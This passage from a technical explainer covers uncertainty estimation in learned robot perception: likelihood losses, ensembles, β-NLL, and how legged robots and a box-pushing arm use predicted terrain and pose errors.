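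The gap at the edge of the box is more dangerous. A Gaussian with a mean of −2 cm and a standard deviation of 8.7 cm gives a drop of 40 cm or more a probability of about 1 in 150,000, when the true probability is 1 in 20. A policy can still use a large $\sigma$ as a sign that something is wrong there, but a planner that calculates the risk of falling from this Gaussian will send the robot over the edge. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians or a heavy-tailed distribution when one Gaussian is too restrictive. A mixture is the natural choice for a gap that hides either floor or a drop, because it can give each possibility its own height and probability.

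### Dropout, ensembles and the combined variance

The method so far trains one network, and its variance output cannot capture whether another equally well-trained network would have given a different estimate. Roboticists commonly add a measure of this model uncertainty in one of two ways.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on and run the same observation through the network many times with different units off. Kendall and Gal treat each pass as an approximate sample from the set of networks that the training data would support. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues use 50 passes per estimate, and averaging them reduced the mean position error in simulation from 6.8 mm to 4.4 mm.

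The other way is to train a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks, each starting from different random weights and trained on the whole dataset in a different order. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout in independent benchmarks, though the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

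Either way, the result is $M$ estimates $\hat y_m$ with variances $\sigma_m^2$. They combine by the formula with which Rana and colleagues merged their policies' actions, so the total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the estimates:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \mathrm{Var}_m(\hat y_m).$$

If two networks predict a height of 0 and 4 cm, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 cm, the average of their variances is 17 cm² and the variance between their predictions is 4 cm². The total variance is $17 + 4 = 21$ cm², which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 cm.

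### Are the two parts independent?

Data uncertainty and model uncertainty can be added without assuming that they are independent, though Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues write that they add them on that assumption. If one of the $M$ networks is picked at random and a height is drawn from its Gaussian, the variance of that height equals the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means, however the variances and means are related. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, derive the formula from this rule, the law of total variance.

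Treating the average variance as pure data uncertainty and the disagreement as all of the model uncertainty is an assumption. Simulator data can't confirm it, because the data shows the total error but not its causes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) notes that nobody can split a single observed error into the two parts without further assumptions.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the split between data variance and network disagreement failing in a small regression problem. The true curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left side of the dataset, and is simple but noisy on the right. An ensemble failed to fit the oscillations, yet the disagreement between its networks stayed low there and its predicted data variance rose instead. The derivation above explains why. If sensor noise causes a 1 cm error and all five networks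 share a 3 cm mistake, each head learns a variance of $1 + 9 = 10$ cm² and the disagreement is zero. The total error of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ cm is correct, but an engineer who trusts the split will wrongly conclude that more training wouldn't help.

Larger experiments gave similar results. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the uncertainty of twelve image-classification methods into a data part and a model part. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method, and they estimate that the images account for a correlation of at most 0.45. This evidence is indirect for terrain heights, because classification uses a different formula for the split.

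Both parts of the estimate, data variance and model uncertainty, can also fail outside the training range. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on inputs from 0 to 10, with noise that grew with the input, and tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. In the test range, the ensemble's data variance stayed flat while the true noise kept growing. With the standard loss, its model uncertainty, measured by disagreement among its members, was also low there. Dropout overestimated model uncertainty on the training data.

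Disagreement within an ensemble also captures only part of the model uncertainty, even when the networks make no mistakes in common. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that because all the networks see the same data, their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not the chance variation in which data was collected. In that paper's experiments, the randomness of training appeared to be the larger part. Simulated data is easy to generate in large amounts, which should make the part due to data collection even smaller.

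*CLEAR* (2025) points out that adding data uncertainty and model uncertainty gives them equal weight. If the data part is too small and the model part too large, scaling the sum by a single correction factor leaves intervals too narrow where data uncertainty dominates and too wide where model uncertainty does. *CLEAR* fits the ratio between the two parts as well as the overall scale. An engineer could do this for a robot's estimator using simulator data, but the fitted ratio would describe the estimator's errors in simulation.

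### How the loss can neglect the mean

The same loss also trains the estimate $\hat y$, which causes the loss's best-known defect. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\hat y$ is $-e/\sigma^2$. Suppose the error and $\sigma$ are both 10 cm near an edge and both 1 cm on open ground. The size of the gradient is then 0.1 near the edge and 1 on open ground, so the estimate with ten times the error gets a tenth of the correction. Under squared error, it would get ten times as much correction as the open-ground estimate.

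This is useful if the edge readings are too noisy to predict, and Kendall and Gal describe it as a way of making training robust to bad data. But early in training, the network also treats patterns it hasn't learned yet as noise. Where the error is large, the predicted variance rises to match it, which shrinks the updates to the estimate and keeps the error large. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates, while one trained with the likelihood loss still missed much of it after 10 million.

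The same problem appeared in a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when something pushes it. The network trained with the likelihood loss fitted the easy cases very closely, but for some of the others it predicted high uncertainty instead of fitting them well. Those were the cases that mattered most, in which the object took part in a non-trivial physical interaction. For a walking robot, the corresponding cases are edges and slips.

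Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each example by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The push on the estimate becomes $-e/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the estimate as squared error would. At the recommended $\beta = 0.5$, the edge and the open ground in the example get equal pushes. The best variance for a fixed estimate doesn't change, because the factor scales the whole derivative without moving its zero. Using $\beta = 0.5$ cut the typical error to a third in the sliding task and cut the error by about 40% in a simulated pick-and-place task.

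Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, did not see this defect when they trained large networks on molecules, faces and tabular data until the mean had converged. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood instead of the accuracy of the mean. Stopping too soon can't fully explain the defect, since 10 million updates did not fix the poor fit to the sine wave. Network size may be part of the explanation, because Seitzer and colleagues also got better fits from larger networks.

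### Variances that shrink to zero

Jordahn and colleagues found that a large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly. Its errors on the training data then go to zero, and so do its predicted variances, which makes it far too confident on new data. The variances often still ranked the cases correctly, and scaling them by one constant fitted on held-out data corrected most of the overconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues also trained the mean first, froze it, and then fitted the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend did for small networks in 1994. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for this method to beat networks that had learned the mean and the variance together. With a simulator, an engineer can easily generate as many new episodes with true values as the fit requires.

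Freezing the mean can cause a problem because the network may have discarded information that affects only the size of the error. For instance, a dirty lens might leave the best height estimate unchanged but double its error, so training only on heights doesn't teach the network to retain information about dirt. Jordahn and colleagues therefore read the variance from the network's intermediate layers, which retain more of the input. The Faithful method has the same weakness, because it trains both outputs together but stops the variance from influencing the shared layers.

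*CAAL* (2026) lists two other kinds of remedy, heavy-tailed distributions and a different parametrization of the Gaussian. In Seitzer and colleagues' tests, losses based on the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the alternative parametrization made training more stable but could reduce accuracy when the data had no noise.

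### Privileged data as a target or as an explanation

In all of these methods the privileged value is the target: the network estimates it, and the head learns the size of the miss. An older line of work uses privileged data to explain why some training labels deserve less trust. Hernández-Lobato, Sharmanska and colleagues (2014), in *Mind the Nuisance*, built a classifier of this kind from a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution over functions. It computes a score $f(x)$ from the ordinary input $x$, adds random noise, and assigns the label 1 if the sum is at least zero. The privileged data $x^*$ sets the standard deviation $\tau$ of the noise, so that

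$$P(y = 1 \mid x, x^*) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\tau(x^*)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With a score of 1, the probability is 0.98 if $\tau$ is 0.5 and 0.58 if $\tau$ is 5. When the privileged data marks an example as difficult, the model makes less effort to fit its label. On new data $x^*$ is missing, so the classifier assumes the same noise everywhere. It has learned a better $f$, but it can't report that a particular new case is difficult. Vapnik and Izmailov's slack function has the same limit.

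The two uses give different results for the 2 cm and 10 cm errors. Suppose the large errors occur when the map has drifted, and the simulator records the drift. A model that takes the drift as an input can output 2 cm when the map hasn't drifted and 10 cm when it has. The uncertainty head receives only the map, so it outputs 7.2 cm in both cases. The robot can't measure the drift either, so 7.2 cm is the correct standard deviation given the information it has.

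In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much privileged data could help from how much of that help remains when the data is no longer available. They describe a later method, TRAM, that more closely resembles the uncertainty head. TRAM trains one output with the privileged data and a second output without it, so that the second approximates the first averaged over the missing information.

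### The sensor model and the behaviour set the answer

The head learns $\mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid o]$, and this average depends on which true values accompany an observation in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid o) \propto p(o \mid y)\, p(y).$$

The sensor model determines $p(o \mid y)$. The terrain generator and the policies that collect the data determine $p(y)$. Engineers choose all of these, and their choices set the number the head outputs.

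If 5% of the simulated gaps hide a 40 cm drop, the head learns to predict an error of 8.7 cm at gaps. In a building where 20% of gaps hide such a drop, the same height estimate has a typical error of 17 cm, but the head still predicts 8.7 cm. If the simulated terrain has no drops, the head learns to predict little error at any gap. Brunner and colleagues therefore added terrain that the robot can't cross, and divided the simulated ground into regions with different random noise settings.

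The pushing network shows how specific these choices are. At each time step the simulated camera loses the box with probability 1/30, for 10 seconds on average. During that time the observation repeats the last visible position and flags it as old. The network can learn from this how the error grows while the box is out of sight. The simulator leaves out the forces that the pusher's own motion causes in the force sensor, so Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues compensated by adding a lot of random force noise. That may well make the estimator more robust, but the predicted variance then reflects the added noise rather than the missing forces.

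The behaviour in the training data matters because the estimator's errors depend on what the robot has just done. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues saved 300 versions of a privileged policy during its training, from random to expert, and used them to record 750,000 trajectories. The expert alone would have produced few clumsy pushes, so the network would have had little data on how large its errors are after one. The policy that eventually uses the estimator may well push clumsily, at least early in its own training, and it will rely on the predicted error when it does.

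## Uncertainty in a walking robot's picture of the ground

A legged robot's camera can measure the height of the ground before the robot steps, but it fails on snow, glass and anything out of sight. The robot's foot measures the height directly when it lands, but by then the robot has committed to the step. Miki and colleagues trained their ANYmal controller to combine the two measurements, and Brunner and colleagues later added an uncertainty head to that controller.

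### Combining vision and touch

Fifty times a second, the controller reads 208 heights from the elevation map, on circles with radii of 8 to 48 cm around each foot. A small network compresses them into a list of 96 numbers, $l_t$. The recurrent network receives this list, the measurements from the joints and body, and its own memory, and outputs a provisional belief $b'_t$. The final belief is

$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(g_a(b'_t)\right),$$

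where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. When it is near 1, that part of the current map passes straight into the belief. When it is near 0, the belief has to come from the recurrent network, whose memory includes what the feet have felt.

During training, a decoder uses the belief to reconstruct the 208 true heights and 50 privileged values, such as friction, contact forces and pushes on the body. On the real robot, the decoder does not affect walking, but engineers can use it to inspect the belief.

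In one such test, ANYmal's sensors missed a block of clear acrylic. The robot walked as if on flat ground until a foot hit the block, and the decoded heights then rose to match it. In another test, Miki and colleagues covered the sensors, so the controller received random numbers in place of heights. The robot bumped into the first of two stairs, climbed both, and landed hard on its front feet on the way down. But touch can correct a height only after contact, and at a deep drop the robot doesn't make contact until it is already falling.

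The gate values control how much of the map enters the belief, but they don't measure how wrong the belief is. In a simulated test on a grid of blocks of different heights, the squared error of the decoded heights was 37% larger with heavy map noise than with light noise. On gently rough ground, the error was slightly smaller with heavy noise. To estimate its error, a network that can tell a noisy map from a clean one still needs to learn how much the noise matters on each kind of terrain.

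The gate improves the estimates themselves. On the grid of blocks with light noise, the squared error was 36% lower than in a version without the gate. With heavy noise it was only 5% lower, as one would expect if the gate mostly shuts out the map then.

The controller also hesitated when the map showed a step higher than 32 cm, because such steps had lowered its reward in training. Where the map had a gap, it filled in level ground, so it had no comparable reason to hesitate.

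### Adding a predicted error to the belief

Brunner and colleagues first changed the simulated world, giving each region its own noise settings and adding obstacles that no policy could cross. The earlier controller was trained with noise settings that applied to the whole map, apart from height offsets that differed between patches of ground. With separate regions, a robot can walk from a well-mapped area into a badly mapped one, and it can turn back or go around. If the noise were the same everywhere, turning back would gain nothing. The impassable obstacles also meant that walking blindly into a noisy region could end badly.

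The decoder now outputs a predicted variance along with each reconstructed value, and the likelihood loss trains both against the simulator's true values. To add model uncertainty, the controller runs each encoder and decoder in an ensemble several times with dropout on. It averages the resulting beliefs and combines data and model uncertainty into a total variance. The part of the network that chooses the action receives the joint and body measurements, the average belief and the total variance. It doesn't receive the reconstructed heights directly.

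When a simulated robot approaches a hidden pit, the decoded ground is flat where the pit should be, with or without the uncertainty head. The head also outputs a large uncertainty for the points around the front left foot and a smaller one for those around the front right. These uncertainties mark the heights that the policy shouldn't rely on.

The first two training stages follow those of the earlier controller. A teacher learns to walk by reinforcement learning, then a student learns to imitate it. The new student also learns to predict the size of its errors during imitation. In a third stage, it trains further by reinforcement learning, using its own uncertainty as an input.

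The third stage is necessary because the teacher never demonstrates caution. The reward has no extra penalty for risk, so the student becomes cautious only where caution raises the average reward. Suppose 5% of gaps hide a drop, crossing safely earns 1 and stopping earns 0. If the penalty for a fall is 30, crossing earns $0.95 - 1.5 = -0.55$ on average and the policy should stop. If the penalty is 10, crossing earns $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ on average and the policy should cross, even though its uncertainty is the same. The robot's caution thus depends on the penalty for falling and on how often simulated gaps hide drops.

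### Refusals in simulation

To test the result, Brunner and colleagues sent the simulated robot across flat ground to a goal beyond a region of noisy heights. They ran each policy 20 times at each noise level, from no noise to the strongest noise used in training, and counted the number of runs, $N_R$, in which the robot refused to enter the region. The score is the share of runs that ended in refusal, $R = N_R/20$.

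The student refused to go on only after its final stage, fine-tuning. Besides stopping, the fine-tuned policy slowed down, took smaller steps, walked around the region or stepped backwards out of it. The imitation stage had already trained the uncertainty head, so a good estimate of the error did not by itself make the robot careful.

The other comparison was between two fine-tuned policies with the same architecture, only one of which received explicit uncertainty as an input. That policy began to avoid the region at lower noise levels than the other. This supports the value of the extra input, but it also suggests that a policy can learn to avoid such regions without it. A recurrent network that receives jumbled heights can probably learn to recognize them as jumbled, even if it doesn't output a variance.

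The score is a limited measure of safety. The ground under the noise was flat, so every refusal was unnecessary in hindsight, and the test could not measure how many falls caution prevents. A robot that never moved would score 1 at every noise level, so the noise-free runs are an essential control. With 20 runs, a refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so small differences between the policies could easily be due to chance.

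### Refusals on the real robot

Brunner and colleagues tested a real ANYmal-D in two situations. They first put the robot on a box whose edges hid the floor from its cameras, and an operator commanded it to walk off. The robot stayed on the box. They then covered the front depth camera with tape, which left the ground ahead unknown. The robot walked forward only after its side cameras had seen the area.

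The taped camera gives stronger evidence that the robot's behaviour followed the information available to it, because the robot stopped when the map was empty and started again when the map filled in. At the edge of the box, a robot that had become too cautious to move would have done just as well. In both cases the robot stopped instead of turning to look, and Brunner and colleagues leave the turning to future work. Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, have since trained a simulated quadruped to aim its camera before it commits to a route.

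Both hardware tests are demonstrations. Brunner and colleagues do not report the number of trials, the errors between predicted and true heights, or coverage figures. The refusals show that the policy's response to missing terrain carried over from simulator to robot, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the predicted errors were the right size.

A robot that stops at a gap and walks on well-mapped floor can still have uncertainty estimates that are wrong by a large factor. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 8.7 cm at the gap and 1 cm on the floor, and the policy has learned to stop when the estimate exceeds 4 cm. If every estimate on the real robot is half what it should be, the estimate at the gap is 4.35 cm and the robot still stops. If every estimate is three times too large, the estimate on the floor is 3 cm and the robot still walks. Any scale factor between 0.46 and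 4 produces the same behaviour, which leaves the scale unknown by a factor of almost nine. A trained policy responds more gradually than this threshold, but two extreme situations still can't determine the scale. Testing situations in between, such as a partly visible floor or a map that gets worse in known steps, would narrow the range.

Simulation results from the policy without an uncertainty head suggest that the refusals could also come from something other than that head. Finding the cause on hardware would require testing both policies on the box.

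*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can use an uncertainty output well even if the output has no physical scale. The system trains a Unitree Go2 to ignore its depth camera when the images are bad. The student predicts the 64 numbers that the teacher uses to encode the terrain, with a variance for each. A separate gate receives these variances, among other inputs, and learns from labels that mark which training images the simulator has corrupted. When the gate closes, the policy receives zeros in place of the terrain code and the robot walks by touch. In tests on flat ground and stairs, with five trials per combination of terrain and speed, the robot failed only on stairs under strong artificial motion blur.

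Wang and colleagues describe the variance as a relative signal, not a calibrated measure of terrain error. In training, they set the student's target to zero for corrupted images, which makes the difference especially large. A student that detects the corruption can predict this target almost perfectly, so the correct variance is small even though the robot can't see the ground at all. The gate can still learn to close because the training includes explicit labels for corruption.

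### Uncertainty in the map

*AME-2* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) moves the uncertainty from the policy to the elevation map. The system runs on ANYmal-D and the two-legged TRON1.

1. The program projects the depth points from the current camera frame onto a grid of 4 cm cells, about 2 m long and 1.2 m wide. If several points fall into one cell, it keeps the highest. Empty cells get a fixed low value.
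2. A small convolutional network, a type of network common in image processing, outputs a height and a log-variance for every cell. A learned gate keeps the measured height where the view is clear and replaces it where the cell is noisy or empty.
3. The program uses odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own position, to place these cells in a larger map that stores a height and a variance for each location.
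4. The policy reads 504 points from the larger map. Each point has three coordinates and an uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues computed the network's training labels from terrain geometry, without simulating any physics. Their virtual terrains included the policy's training grounds, stacked boxes, random height fields and floating boxes, with many shapes that the robot could never cross. They traced rays onto the surfaces to get the true heights, then corrupted each height grid with noise, missing points, outliers and simulated occlusions, and trained the network to recover the original. Training used 54 million frames and took less than an hour.

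The loss is β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps the network from predicting a large variance on hard cases instead of improving its estimates. Zhang and colleagues also give more weight to frames in which the true terrain is rough, so that flat ground doesn't dominate the training. This terrain weighting affects what the variance means, because the weights depend on the true terrain and the network receives only the damaged grid.

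If frames with a drop get four times the weight of frames without one, the network learns to treat the gap that hides a 40 cm drop in 5% of cases as if it hid one in 17%. Its height estimate moves from 2 cm to 7 cm below level, and it predicts a standard deviation of 15 cm, although the estimate's typical error over the actual mix of training frames is 10 cm. The weighting makes the robot more careful at possible drops, which may well be desirable, but the network's predicted uncertainty no longer matches its actual errors, even in the simulator.

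### Fusing predictions over time

Most cells appear in many camera frames, so the program must combine successive predictions. The standard method treats each prediction as an independent measurement and adds their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. For a hidden cell, this makes the stored error far too small. If the network predicts an error of 8.7 cm in 25 successive frames, the method reduces the stored error to 1.7 cm, although the extra frames give no new information about the floor behind the edge.

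Zhang and colleagues use a rule that they call Probabilistic Winner-Take-All. Let $\sigma_{\text{old}}^2$ be the variance stored in a cell and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the new prediction. The program first limits how confident the new prediction may be:

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \max\left(\sigma_t^2,\; 0.5\,\sigma_{\text{old}}^2\right).$$

It discards the prediction if $\hat\sigma_t^2$ is at least 1.5 times the stored variance, unless the corresponding standard deviation is below 20 cm. Otherwise the new height and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ replace the stored pair with probability

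$$p = \frac{1/\hat\sigma_t^2}{1/\hat\sigma_t^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}.$$

If the new prediction loses the draw, the cell keeps its old values. The program never averages two heights.

For a hidden cell with a stored error of 10 cm and a new prediction of 10 cm, $p$ is one half, and the stored error stays at 10 cm whether or not the prediction replaces the stored estimate. Repeating the same prediction never lowers it. If the robot then sees over the edge and the network predicts an error of 2 cm, the limit raises the new variance from 4 to 50 cm². The prediction then replaces the stored estimate with probability 2/3, and if it does, the cell stores an error of 7.1 cm. Getting down to 2 cm takes five such replacements, or about eight frames on average, so a single overconfident frame can do little damage.

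The drawback is that the stored number isn't the variance of the stored height. After the first winning frame in this example, the height is accurate to about 2 cm, but the map gives an error of 7.1 cm. Even with a perfectly calibrated network, the fused map would overstate its errors for the first few frames.

The rule can also lose good information. If a cell with a 2 cm error passes out of sight and the network starts predicting a 10 cm error for it, each new frame has about a 4% chance of overwriting the better value. After 25 such frames, there is a 62% chance that the better value has been overwritten. Some overwriting is useful, because the ground can move and make an old measurement wrong.

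### How the policy learns to use the map

In *AME-2*, the same mapping program runs in the simulator and on the robot, so the student trains on the program's actual output, including its blurred edges and slow updates. This is practical because the network processes 1,000 simulated robots at once in less than 0.3 ms on a graphics card, and the whole program takes about 5 ms per frame on the real robot's processor. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, had trained an earlier version of the controller with artificial noise and drift on its heights and used a conventional mapping program on the hardware, so the artificial noise had to imitate that program's errors.

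A teacher policy first learns from true heights. The student then trains with both reinforcement learning and imitation. To help it learn what the uncertainty channel means, Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupt some of its map data. They replace the height at 1% of the map points with a random value and attach a variance above 1 m². A policy that trusts these points will stumble, so training favours ignoring heights with very large variances. By contrast, 10% of the simulated robots get a complete map with a fixed standard deviation of 5 cm.

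### What the ablations and trials measured

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty channel helps by training a student without it. In simulation, both students did well on the training terrains. On four new terrains, the student with the channel did better overall. This is evidence that the uncertainty values carry useful information about the ground, but any consistent scale would have worked, because the policy had trained on output from the same mapping program.

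Zhang and colleagues also tested the student with the uncertainty channel on depth data that had more missing and false points than in training. The success rate did not fall, and in some cases it rose slightly. They attribute this to the larger uncertain regions, which make the policy more conservative. Switching off the front upper camera did little harm on most terrains but caused trouble at high obstacles, which the robot needs that camera to see.

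Another comparison scored the map itself using the training loss, which combines the accuracy of the heights with the quality of the variances. A lower loss is better. The alternatives were the same network trained only on the policy's own terrains and a recurrent network that predicts the whole local map from memory.

| Mapping method | Stepping stones | Stones, beams and high platform | Parkour with obstacles | Rubble | Average |
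|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame network with fusion | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.036 | −0.111 | 0.046 |
| Same, trained on fewer terrains | 0.104 | 0.234 | 0.087 | −0.075 | 0.088 |
| Recurrent network | 0.316 | 0.135 | 0.066 | −0.176 | 0.085 |

Training on more varied terrain helped everywhere. The comparison with the recurrent network is less clear. That network scored better on two of the four terrains, and its average was worse mainly because of the stepping stones. One of those two terrains was the course with the high platform. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained a student to walk with the recurrent map, the student failed on that course after the map showed solid floor under its feet where there was none. A map can score well on average over thousands of cells and still be wrong at the few cells under a foot, where errors can make the robot fall.

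On hardware, ANYmal-D moved back and forth over an unfamiliar parkour course at up to 2 m/s and crossed a beam 19 cm wide. TRON1 walked over a platform 38 cm high, a gap and a staircase. Zhang and colleagues also show maps that ANYmal-D built on unfamiliar terrain, with a line at each point marking the uncertainty. The maps capture gaps and supports, and the uncertainty is larger where the cameras had no view. But nobody checked the maps against independent measurements of the courses, so the trials show what the robots could cross, not how large the map errors were.

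### Which simulator errors reach each estimate

The two designs use similar labels but place the uncertainty at different points in the system.

| | Brunner and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the uncertainty | The policy's recurrent belief | Each cell of the elevation map |
| Input to the estimate | Map heights, joint and body measurements, memory | Depth points from one frame, later combined using odometry |
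| Label | True heights and other privileged values in a physics simulation | True heights on virtual surfaces, without physics |
| Model uncertainty | Ensemble and dropout | None, since there is a single network |
| Effect of touching the ground | Can change the estimate and its uncertainty | None on the map |

The belief draws on joint and body measurements, so errors in simulated motors, contacts and friction can distort its uncertainty. If the real robot's rubber feet compress more than the simulated ones, the recurrent network receives a contact pattern that was absent from its training, and its predicted error may be wrong even where the map is perfect. The map network in *AME-2* takes no input from the legs, so these simulation errors can't affect its variance, though they can still affect the policy that uses the map.

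The recurrent belief has the advantage that a footstep can correct it. On a foam block or deep snow, the camera measures the top surface clearly, so both designs should start with a small predicted error. When the foot sinks in, the recurrent belief can lower its height estimate and revise the uncertainty. The map in *AME-2* still shows firm ground at the same height with the same small variance, and only the policy's short history of joint measurements can reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues accordingly list snow and high grass as conditions that their controllers aren't designed for.

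The map is particularly vulnerable to odometry errors. When the robot's position estimate drifts, all the new cells shift together, but the fusion rule has no term for this error. Zhang and colleagues randomly shift the heights by up to 3 cm during training, so the policy learns to tolerate some drift, but the stored variances don't reflect it. Brunner and colleagues' head can in principle learn the effect of drift if the simulator's random noise settings resemble it.

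Both networks learn to predict large errors where the input looks incomplete or disordered, but real depth cameras can also produce false heights that look orderly. Miki and colleagues found that a reflective metal floor appeared in ANYmal's map as a trench. If the simulator damages its maps only with random noise and missing points, the training data contains no clean-looking trenches that aren't there. The uncertainty head will probably predict a small error for such a trench, because surfaces with clear edges were nearly always real in its training data.

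## Policies that act on their own uncertainty

An uncertain robot can choose an action that is safe whatever the truth is, as Brunner and colleagues' ANYmal did when it stayed on the box. It can also gather more information, for instance by turning a camera or feeling for the floor with a foot.

A robot can often do much better by resolving its uncertainty before it acts. Take again the gap that hides a drop in 5% of cases, where the reward for crossing safely is 1 and the penalty for a fall is 30, so the cautious robot stops and gets 0. Suppose the robot can lean over the edge and look, with a penalty of 0.1 for the lost time. It crosses in the 95% of cases where there is floor and stops in the rest, for an average reward of $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$. If the penalty for a fall is only 10, a robot that can't look should cross, for an average of 0.45, but looking still gives 0.85. For this gap,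 looking is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.95 minus the average reward of the best action without looking.

A policy that investigates is also harder to learn than a cautious one. A cautious policy only has to respond to its present uncertainty, while an investigating policy has to learn which actions will reduce that uncertainty, remember the result and use it later, with a reward that arrives only at the end. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of investigation active perception when the robot only moves a sensor, and interactive perception when it also changes its surroundings, for example by pushing something.

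### A box that the camera keeps losing

The box-pushing robot of Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues learned interactive perception without any reward for it. Its arm pushes a box across a table to a target position and orientation. A camera just above the pusher reads markers on the box, but the markers are often blocked by the pusher or out of view. The robot can always measure the pusher's position and the force on it. In simulation, a run succeeds if the robot brings the 12 by 10 cm box to within 1 cm and 15 degrees of the target in 20 seconds.

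Training has three stages.

1. A privileged policy learns to push by reinforcement learning, with the true pose of the box as input and no occlusions.
2. The 300 saved versions of that policy generate 750,000 trajectories, and a sensor model adds noise and occlusions that hide the box for most of a typical run. A recurrent estimator learns from this data to output the pose of the box and a variance for each part of it, averaged over 50 dropout passes.
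3. A new policy learns to push with the occlusions switched on. At every step, the finished estimator supplies the estimated pose and its standard deviations in place of the true pose.

The third stage uses the same reward as the first, which does not directly reward knowing where the box is. The policy receives 50 for reaching the target, loses 10 for leaving the workspace, and receives small amounts for being close to the target and moving slowly.

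On separate test data, the estimators had these average errors:

| Estimator | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reading alone | 49.83 mm | 22.56° |
| Network with squared-error loss | 7.62 mm | 2.51° |
| Network with likelihood loss | 6.83 mm | 2.46° |
| Likelihood loss and dropout averaging | 4.42 mm | 2.10° |

The likelihood loss and dropout are meant to measure uncertainty, but here they also made the position estimates more accurate. The likelihood loss cut the position error by 10%, which Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues attribute to the smaller weight it gives to noisy examples. Averaging the dropout passes cut the error by another 35%.

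### Where the improvement came from

The policies differed much more than the estimators. "Full estimator" here means the one with both the likelihood loss and dropout averaging.

| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Trained with the full estimator, uncertainty as an input | 94% |
| Trained with the full estimator, no uncertainty input | 92% |
| Privileged policy, run on the full estimator's output | 83% |
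| Trained with the squared-error estimator | 64% |
| Student that imitates the privileged policy | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning directly from observations | 12% |

Most of the gain comes from a better estimate. Replacing the squared-error estimator with the full one raises success from 64% to 92%, while telling the policy how uncertain the estimate is adds two points. A few millimetres probably matter this much because the target allows an error of only 1 cm, and the squared-error estimator's average error is three quarters of that. Estimate quality also mattered more than training with an estimator. The privileged policy, which had trained without one, succeeded 83% of the time with the full estimator, more often than a policy trained throughout with the squared-error one. Training with the full estimator raised success to 92%.

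The last two points are hard to distinguish from chance because each configuration was trained only three times. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because a policy can learn from experience to recognize when the estimator is unreliable, even without an explicit signal. It could learn, for example, that the estimate gets worse after a sharp turn. The gap stayed small when they made the occlusions longer. Compared with never hiding the box, hiding it until the end of the run lowered success by 6.7% with the uncertainty input and 8.3% without it. The robot also usually has time to correct a push in the wrong direction with another push, so it needs a warning less than a robot at the edge of a drop would.

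The student's 38% is a weak result for imitation, partly because the student learned only from recordings of the privileged policy. Miki and colleagues' student instead walked under its own control during training.

### Extra touches

In one simulated run, the camera saw the box only at the start. The privileged policy, running on the estimates, pushed at once and turned the box sharply. The estimator's error and its predicted uncertainty both grew, and the run ended outside the workspace. The policy trained with uncertainty turned the box gradually, switched the face it was pushing on, and switched again shortly before the target. The predicted uncertainty dropped steeply at that last switch.

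The drop results from the box's geometry. Touching one face determines the box's position perpendicular to that face, but not along it. Touching the neighbouring face provides the missing coordinate.

In 20,000 simulated episodes, the uncertainty-aware policy switched contact 4.22 times per episode, compared with 2.68 for the privileged policy. This is evidence of information gathering, but the privileged policy also ran without occlusions. A robot that loses track of the box will push it the wrong way more often, and the count includes the switches it makes to correct those mistakes from another side. Counting switches for the policy without the uncertainty input, under the same occlusions, would help separate the causes. Given its 92% success, that policy may well have learned to gather information too.

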